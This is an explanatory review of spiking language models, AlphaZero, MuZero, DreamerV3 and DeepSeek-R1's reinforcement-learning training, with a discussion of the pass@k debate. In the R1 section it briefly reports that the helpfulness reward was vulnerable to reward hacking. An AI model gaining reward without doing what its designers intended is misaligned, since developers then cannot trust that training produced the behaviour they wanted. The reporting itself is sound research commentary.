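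Version 2.0 improves the conversion. It starts from Qwen3-4B and needed 14 billion tokens of further pretraining, a tenth as many as version 1.0. The team first trained the new model to imitate the original's outputs and internal signals. They also used better training text. To find which attention layers mattered most, they replaced one at a time, then gave the most important layers a more precise form of attention that selects relevant blocks of earlier text. The pretrained model averaged 66.3% over eight tests, compared with 69.6% for Qwen3-4B and 65.2% for Qwen2.5-3B.

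The gap is wider on harder tasks. After training on instructions, version 2.0 scored 52.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Qwen3-4B scored 72.3%. The versions that write out their reasoning differed more on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, where SpikingBrain scored 33.3% and Qwen scored 76.7%. Further training on answers graded by Qwen's reasoning model raised SpikingBrain's score to 46.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the training data, which is plausible because Qwen's reasoning model had been through more training of this kind. These scores come from a version without spikes, so they are not evidence against spikes.

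### What causes the speed

To separate the effects of the changes, Pan and colleagues converted a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different combinations of them and 5 billion tokens of training. The table below includes HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Changes to the model | HellaSwag | MMLU | Time to first token, 128,000-token prompt |
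|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 61.8% | 12.6 seconds |
| Spikes | 59.6% | 61.2% | 12.6 seconds |
| New attention | 57.9% | 56.1% | 4.7 seconds |
| New attention and spikes | 57.4% | 54.9% | 4.7 seconds |
| New attention, experts and spikes | 57.8% | 55.0% | 5.1 seconds |

The new attention mechanism accounts for all of the speedup and most of the loss in accuracy. Spikes reduce accuracy slightly and don't change the running time, because a graphics processor handles them as ordinary integers.

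The claimed 100-fold speed-up therefore comes from linear attention, and it is partly extrapolated. Pan and colleagues measured a 26.5-fold speed-up at 1 million tokens on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. At 4 million tokens, they timed only SpikingBrain and estimated Qwen2.5's time from the trend at shorter lengths. For version 2.0, they timed both models at 4 million tokens and found a 10-fold speed-up, from 471 seconds to 46. The speed-up is smaller for version 2.0, which trades some speed for more precise attention.

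The time taken to start an answer at 4 million tokens also doesn't show how much of the prompt either version can use well. In another test on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers hid a fact in a long text and asked for it back. With 4,000 tokens of text, the new attention found the fact 97% of the time, nearly as often as full attention. With 8,000 tokens, it succeeded only 44% of the time, compared with 98% for full attention. More and better training data could narrow the gap, as Pan and colleagues argue, and version 2.0 has a stronger design. But on RULER, a test of long-text skills, version 2.0 still scored 50.9% at 32,000 tokens, compared with 62.3% for Qwen3-4B.

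### Theoretical energy

Pan and colleagues calculated the 40-fold energy saving rather than measuring it. They multiplied the number of operations per connection by published figures for the energy each operation uses on 45-nanometre chips, which are an old generation.

A conventional network does one multiplication and one addition per connection. Together these use 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) with 16-bit numbers and 0.23 picojoules with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit addition alone uses 0.03 picojoules. SpikingBrain does an average of 1.13 additions per connection, so it uses 1.13 × 0.03, or about 0.034 picojoules per connection. This is about 43 times less than the 16-bit figure and 6.8 times less than the 8-bit figure.

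Most of the difference between those two ratios comes from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which saves a factor of 6.5 and which conventional models can also do. Spikes save a further factor of 6.8 by replacing multiplications with additions. The number of operations per connection rises slightly, from 1 to 1.13, so by this count the silent steps only limit the increase.

The biggest omission is the energy needed to fetch the weights from memory, which can exceed the energy for the arithmetic. Pan and colleagues point out that a suitable chip could reduce memory traffic by up to 18.4% by skipping the weights of silent neurons. Suppose an 8-bit model spends 20% of its energy on arithmetic and 80% on moving data. Cutting the arithmetic energy by a factor of 6.8 and the data movement by 18.4% would leave about 68% of the original energy use. That saving of about a third is useful but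 much smaller than the 85% saving on arithmetic alone.

Even the 18.4% may be optimistic. Memory delivers data in blocks, so a chip often has to fetch a silent neuron's weights along with those of its active neighbors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They add that their calculation leaves out the circuits that detect and route spikes, and that the number of spikes varies with the input.

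For version 2.0 they also designed a circuit for the spiking arithmetic and simulated it gate by gate with real inputs from the network. At 500 megahertz it drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for a conventional 8-bit circuit, and took up 71% less area. The simulation includes the control circuits and is much better evidence than the earlier calculation. But power is energy per second, and the results do not give the time each circuit needs for the same job. The spiking circuit takes in each number over up to seven steps. If that makes it slower, it saves less energy per answer than the power figures suggest, and possibly none.

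### A language model on Loihi 2

Results from neuromorphic chips are scarce. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, cite a project by Zhu and colleagues that ran a language model on several of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The model used up to 10 times less energy than it would on small graphics processors used in portable devices, with up to four times the throughput. Running a model on chips uses energy that a calculation like SpikingBrain's omits, but Xu and colleagues do not describe how Zhu's group obtained its energy figure.

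A 10-fold saving would be impressive, but it is weak support for SpikingBrain's method, because Zhu's model avoids multiplication in a different way. It restricts its weights to three values, in effect −1, 0 and 1, so multiplying by a weight only means adding a number, subtracting it or ignoring it. Its activations stay at 16 bits, whereas SpikingBrain avoids multiplication by turning activations into spikes. Zhu's result supports using Loihi 2 for language models, but it does not show whether spike coding is the best way to use such a machine.

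### Other spiking language models

Xu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SpikingBrain, applied a similar method to Meta's LLaMA2 and called the result SDLLM. They rounded the activations to 4-bit integers and sent each integer as that number of spikes, positive or negative. They mixed the activations together before rounding so that the errors did not concentrate on the features most important to the model. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 66.4% over six question-answering tests, compared with 70.4% for the original model and 59.7% for a conventional 4-bit version. The advantage over the 4-bit version comes from better rounding, which a conventional model could also use.

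Xu and colleagues estimate that SDLLM needs 0.67 joules, about a sixth of the 3.97 joules the 4-bit model needs, but they count only 13% fewer operations for SDLLM. Dividing energy by operations shows that they assumed 4.6 picojoules per operation for the conventional models and 0.9 for SDLLM, so nearly all of the saving comes from the assumed energy per operation. Their figure for the energy of an addition is also 30 times the one in the SpikingBrain calculation. The two teams count operations differently, which explains some of this difference but also means that their energy totals are not comparable.

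In SpikingBrain and SDLLM, the timing of a spike matters only as part of a code for an integer. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) instead encode each number entirely in the timing of a spike. Each neuron fires at most once in a fixed window. A spike in the middle of the window means zero, an earlier one means a positive number and a later one means a negative number. If the window is 10 units long, a spike at 3 means 2 and a spike at 6 means −1. They trained their models in this form from the start, on conventional graphics processors. The largest has 1.5 billion weights, the same as the biggest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

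The large model averaged 49.5% over eight language tests, not far below GPT-2's 51.6%. It fell further behind at predicting text, which is measured by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower is better, and the spiking model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 26.6, compared with 20.4 for GPT-2. When it had to supply the last word of a passage, which often depends on something much earlier, it was right 39.4% of the time, compared with 51.2% for GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that small timing errors build up over a long text, and they call closing this gap the main open problem for such models. The two models also learned from different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spikes.

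Zhao and colleagues are more cautious in their claims about energy than most of the field. They report only an estimated number of spikes, which they call a proxy for energy use. The estimate is 0.8 spikes per neuron for their language-understanding model, compared with 1.2 and 3.2 for two earlier spiking models. They point out that on real chips, memory, communication and precise timing can use more energy than the spikes, and that this energy use doesn't fall when there are fewer spikes. They therefore claim no overall advantage over conventional networks.

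### Whether cheaper computation is enough

So far, spikes have not made language models more capable. In SpikingBrain, they reduce accuracy by a point or two, and the energy they would save depends on chips that nobody has yet built for the model. The one-spike models might in principle learn something that conventional networks do not, since spikes shape their training from the beginning, but there is no sign of this in the results.

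Advocates can reply that saving energy lets developers use more computation. Language models have improved largely because developers have given them more weights, more training text and more time to reason before each answer. If spikes cut the energy for all this by a factor of five, a developer with the same electricity supply could train a bigger model or let it reason for longer, and the result might well be more capable. Spikes would then contribute to general intelligence without improving any individual computation.

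This is a good argument if the saving is real and larger than what conventional hardware can achieve by other means. The SpikingBrain team's own work shows that conventional hardware is strong competition. They also made a version of 2.0, usable today, that runs on Nvidia's H100s with 8-bit floating-point numbers. It lost 0.24% of its average score, compared with 0.69% for the spiking version, and started its answers between 1.03 and 2.5 times as fast as the 16-bit model, depending on prompt length. To make the case for spikes, somebody would need to run the same model on a neuromorphic chip and on a good conventional one, and measure the energy per answer with all the memory included.

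## AlphaZero: reinforcement learning without human examples

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in December 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without training on human games, whereas SpikingBrain got most of its abilities from text that people had written. AlphaZero began with random moves, played millions of games against itself and went on to beat a leading program in each game. Earlier chess champions such as Stockfish evaluated positions using rules that strong players and programmers had refined over decades.

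### The self-play loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v that estimates the result of the game, from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search looks ahead from the current position, using the network to choose which lines of play to explore.

This kind of search is called *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in the running average of every move that led there. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, then chose a move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that had tried it. These proportions, π, are usually a better guide than the network's initial estimate,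 because the search looks several moves ahead.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the following error for each position:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training raises the estimate. The second term is a sum over all moves a, and is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. If the network gave a move 70% but only 500 of the 800 simulations tried it, training pulls the probability toward 62.5%. The last term keeps the weights small.

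The improved network plays the next games, so its better guesses improve the search, which then produces better training targets. At first the network's guesses are worthless, and the only reliable information comes from finished games. The network learns to recognise positions that are nearly won or lost, and the search can then use those estimates to assess earlier positions.

### Choosing between two moves

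The search has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has barely tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule in full, with the constants that AlphaZero used. Each simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q is the move's average value so far, here on a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win). P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. Everything after Q is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

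Suppose a player has two legal moves and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has an average value of 0.55 after 80 simulations, and the network gave it a probability of 0.7. Move B has an average of 0.50 after 20 simulations and a probability of 0.3.

A: 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 10 / 81 = 0.658

B: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 10 / 21 = 0.679

The search tries B next because it has tried B much less than A, even though A has the better average. If three more simulations leave B's average at 0.50, B's score drops to 0.659 while A's rises to 0.660, and the search returns to A. If those simulations find a strong continuation for B, B's average rises and the search keeps exploring it.

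### Results in chess, shogi and Go

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports AlphaZero's 100-game matches against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller evaluation. The numbers of self-play games below come from the 2017 training runs.

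| Game | Opponent | Self-play games | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses | Won 61% of games |

The 2018 chess result is more convincing than the 2017 one. In 2017 each program had one minute per move, whereas in 2018 each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish also ran on 44 processor cores in 2018, as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. The Go result is less impressive than it looks, because the opponent was a version of AlphaGo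 Zero trained for 700,000 steps, and DeepMind eventually trained that program for 3.1 million.

Training took 9 hours for chess and 12 for shogi. For Go it took 34 hours in 2017 and 13 days in 2018. These times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games. It trained the networks on newer TPUs, using 64 in 2017 and 16 in 2018. On a single chip, generating the chess games would have taken about five years. A person who played ten games a day for 70 years would play about 255,000 games, and AlphaZero played more than 170 times as many in its chess training.

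AlphaZero had some human help. Its designers gave it the rules, laid out the network's inputs to match the board, and adjusted the randomness in its play to the typical number of legal moves. The rules were the most valuable part because they let the search calculate exactly what position each move would produce. Doctors have no comparable way to simulate a patient. Still, AlphaZero discovered many common human chess openings by itself, and researchers have since taught grandmasters some of its less familiar ideas.

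### MuZero: planning without the rules

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the rules in the search with a learned model. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A second part predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible action. A third predicts the best moves and the eventual result from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. MuZero can then search several moves ahead by applying the second part repeatedly.

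Training compares five steps of MuZero's predictions with the actual rewards, the moves that the search preferred and the results. It doesn't require the hidden state to look like the board, so the model can ignore anything that doesn't affect the choice of move, such as the scenery in a video game. MuZero still relied on the real game for the legal moves in the current position and for the final result.

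MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games without giving it a simulator for planning. On a scale where 100% is a human tester's score, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. It used 20 billion frames of experience per game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. A version that reused old experience more used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of 731%.

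Planning helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had up to 100 times as long to search as in training. In Atari, its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and it played well with just one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari, and that the network had absorbed much of the benefit of search during training.

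### DreamerV3 and the Minecraft diamond

Reinforcement learning usually needs experts to adjust many settings for each new kind of task. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, which is designed to avoid this by using the same settings for every task. Its *world model* compresses each observation into a short code, then predicts the next code and the reward for a given action. Two other networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow, learn from 16-step sequences that the world model generates. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment, and its experience there improves the world model. When it acts, DreamerV3 uses the actor's choice without any search.

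Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's also learns to reconstruct what the agent observes. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on this part of the training. This is likely because every image gives the model something to learn, even when the agent has gone thousands of steps without a reward.

Much of the work went into keeping learning stable when rewards and observations differ greatly in size. One technique replaces a number x with sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1). A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.91, so the same settings can suit both a game that scores in ones and a game that scores in thousands.

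Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robots and memory tests. It matched or beat specialised methods in nearly every comparison, and outperformed MuZero on Atari with far less computation. When limited to two hours of play per Atari game, it beat most rivals but not EfficientZero, a more complicated system. EfficientZero's results are hard to compare because it restarted levels early.

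DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a randomly generated world and make tools from what they find. Getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires a series of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which Hafner and colleagues put at about 100 days of game time. Each agent trained on one graphics processor for nine days, with no human examples. The other algorithms in the comparison got no further than the iron pickaxe. But *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally.

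The researchers also made the task easier. The agent received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond, and could craft an item with a single action instead of moving a mouse around a menu. Blocks broke within a few steps instead of hundreds. In the normal game, an untrained agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would have to pick the same one 400 times in a row to break a block, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. The change is reasonable, but it shows how much people know before they start, since even a child who has never played Minecraft will try holding the button down.

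### A general algorithm and a general agent

AlphaZero's designers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. A chess player who takes up shogi already understands threats, sacrifices and king safety, but AlphaZero's shogi network started with no knowledge of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the trained shogi network cannot play Go well. MuZero and DreamerV3 likewise produced a new agent for each task. All three are fairly general *algorithms*, meaning that the same procedure can learn many tasks. A general *agent* would be a single trained system that could do many tasks, including some it had not trained on.

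Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence counts an agent's performance in every possible world, and AlphaZero's chess network would do well in one and hardly anywhere else. The definition also allows an agent to learn as it goes, so the whole DreamerV3 program could count as the agent. It would do better because it can start learning in any world that provides observations and rewards, but its score would include all the failures of its early training, which in Minecraft could last for weeks of play. Under Chollet's definition, the 44 million practice games count against AlphaZero, though later methods learned some simple games much faster in the two-hour Atari test.

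All of these systems also needed a clear reward. The rules of chess provide one, but Minecraft sets no particular goal, so people chose the diamond and the 12 steps toward it. A reward for teaching a class well is much harder to write down. The agents could also fail millions of times, because losing a simulated game wastes only electricity.

A program can play a single game very well and still have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by exploiting its blind spots without playing strong Go themselves. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full AlphaZero results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged the wider problem that AI systems often fail on "even slightly modified tasks".

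A supporter of reinforcement learning can reply that an agent facing thousands of different tasks in one rich world might have to become general to earn its reward. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, later joined Richard Sutton in proposing that AI should learn mainly from experience. The reply is plausible, but AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 do not test it, because none of them trained a single agent on many different tasks.

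### Later work from the same groups

The researchers behind the game results have since moved in several directions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a modest step toward a general agent. One network handles 20 Minecraft tasks, with an extra input to indicate which one to do, and it controls the game through ordinary mouse and keyboard inputs. It built its world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, learned to imitate the players, and then improved by practising inside the model, all without playing the game itself.

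Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long attempts, while following a list of subtasks that the researchers supplied. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts, compared with 11% for an agent based on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images. Unlike AlphaZero, Dreamer 4 needs human examples, but it can learn where trial and error would be dangerous, as with a real robot.

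There was also some evidence of transfer. In one experiment, the researchers gave the world model videos of all three of Minecraft's regions, but included the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the ordinary landscape. When predicting the effects of actions in the other two regions, which look very different, the model still achieved 76% of the improvement in image accuracy that a full record of actions would have brought. The model did generalise, though only to regions of the same game with the same controls.

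AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained it to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). The checker determines whether an attempt succeeded, as the rules do in chess. Mathematics is far broader than any board game, so this extends the method considerably, but it still depends on an automatic check.

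Another group at DeepMind, which also included Silver, has tried to automate the design of the learning algorithm. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), many agents learn with a trial version of an update rule, the formula that turns experience into changes in the weights. A second training process then adjusts the rule so that later agents learn better. The rule was learned entirely on toy problems, yet agents that used it made some progress on Atari games. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), a 2025 successor called DiscoRL can match or beat human-designed rules on Atari and two other sets of games.

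Discovering the rule requires a lot of experience. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts it at about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in total, for one version of DiscoRL. Researchers have to do this only once, since they can reuse the rule on other games, but each new agent that learns with it still starts untrained.

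## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning applied to a language model

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025. Unlike AlphaZero, which began with random moves, R1 began with a *base model*, a language model that has only been pretrained and has already learned a great deal from human text. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and called the result R1-Zero. It then built R1 by adding further training stages.

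Both models learned from *verifiable rewards*, which come from automatic checks, such as whether a final answer is correct or code passes a test. DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls the model "quite influential" in the field.

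### Training R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually follow pretraining with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. Its researchers thought that human examples often leave out the checking and backtracking that good reasoning needs, so training the model to imitate them might limit its reasoning.

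DeepSeek gave the model problems to solve, including about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model received no worked solutions and no credit for intermediate steps. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because ordinary written proofs are hard to check automatically, unlike the Lean proofs that AlphaProof writes.

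R1-Zero's pretraining text still contained plenty of reasoning, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that text included answers written by OpenAI's models.

Over about 10,000 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest of five levels in a set of competition problems rose from about 55% to 90%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" also became five to seven times as frequent in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. Training didn't reward these words directly, so they presumably spread because answers in which the model checked its work were more often correct. Word counts are a crude measure of reflection, though, and longer answers can contain more of these words.

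### Group relative policy optimization

The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. In an experiment with a 32-billion-weight model, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step. The program scores each answer and calculates its *advantage*:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in its group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65,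 because a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct.

If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A problem the model never solves is therefore useless for training, even if learning to solve it would be valuable.

The program also limits how far each update can go. For each answer, it tries to increase

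min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

where ρ is the probability of the answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the program gains nothing more from a correct answer once the model has become 1.2 times as likely to write it. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the earlier copy from time to time so that a long training run could move well away from its starting point.

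An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This network is usually about as large as the language model, and the prediction is hard because the model may later retract what it has written. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO needs no second network, but it gives every token in an answer the same credit, even tokens in mistaken steps if the answer turned out right.

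DeepSeek also tried and failed to adapt AlphaZero's tree search to language. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Limiting the search left the model stuck on mediocre solutions, and the researchers could not train a network to evaluate partial answers well enough to guide the search.

### The further stages of R1

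R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To fix this, DeepSeek collected thousands of problems, kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. It fine-tuned the base model on the results, then applied reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the programming score.

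DeepSeek then sampled new solutions from this model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on both sets. A final round of reinforcement learning used both problems with checkable answers and general requests. For the general requests, DeepSeek used rewards from two networks it had trained on rankings of answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness reward was vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a model gains reward without doing what the designers wanted.

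Readers often notice that R1's reasoning sounds like a person thinking aloud. DeepSeek attributes this mostly to its own stylistic choices and warns that the first-person voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### Scores, answer length and cost

The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by more conventional methods. The scores are from early 2025, and newer models have since scored much higher.

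| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese contest mathematics | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, contest programming | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces, programming rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
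| IFEval, following explicit instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero improved most on contest mathematics, where it had thousands of similar problems to practise on, and barely improved at repairing software. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time, which scored 79.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. The 2024 problems might have leaked into the pretraining text, so DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 contest, which took place after its training. R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%, so leaked answers cannot explain most of the result.

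R1 was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length, but it wrote much longer answers. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and averaged 711 tokens. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easier problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Giving GPT-4o more attempts did not close the gap. When DeepSeek took GPT-4o's most common answer out of 64, the model's AIME 2024 score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

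DeepSeek estimates that the training cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 processor. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this, with 512 processors running for about 198 hours. The total is the cost of adding reasoning to an existing model, and excludes the pretraining of that model and earlier experiments on a smaller one.

The base model also had to be good enough. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, as the answers only grew longer and more repetitive. A later experiment with a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics raised AIME 2024 accuracy to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. Small models did better still when they were fine-tuned on R1's solutions, a method called *distillation*. A 32-billion-weight model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024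 after its own reinforcement learning, while the same base model scored 72.6% after distillation.

### What the base model could already do

R1-Zero's scores leave open whether reinforcement learning taught the model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems that it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

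pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 7.5% and the trained model 45%. The base model's average becomes higher at ten attempts per problem. With 64 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems and averages 98%, while the trained model averages 50%.

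Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Using mathematics, programming and picture-based problems, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

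They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on, using another 821 problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
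| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

During training, accuracy on a single attempt kept rising while the range of problems the model could solve slowly shrank. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself, although this check covered only two problems.

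Their explanation is that there are so many possible texts that a language model trained from scratch with reinforcement learning would almost never find a correct solution, so it needs a base model that already writes sensible ones. But the base model also limits what it tries. Training rewards the correct solutions it happens to produce, while unusual approaches mostly come out as nonsense and score zero. On this account, reinforcement learning selects among the base model's habits, while distillation can add new ones from a stronger model. Distilled models did beat their base models at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted.

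### Objections to the pass@k argument

The base model's advantage is less consistent than the summary of the study suggests. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. At k = 256, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the 821 harder test problems, three of the six were ahead, each by less than a percentage point. In these runs, reinforcement learning did not much change the range of problems the model could solve.

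A model can also score better at large k by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025) argue that reinforcement learning favors correct reasoning and that pass@k hides this by counting lucky answers. They propose counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and answer are correct. By that measure, they find that the trained model keeps its lead at large k. They also point out that the developers of GRPO had noticed the original effect in 2024, before Yue's group studied it systematically.

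Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers could be lucky guesses, and read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain all of the base model's correct answers, but the AIME sample is tiny, and requiring only one sound solution among hundreds is a lenient standard.

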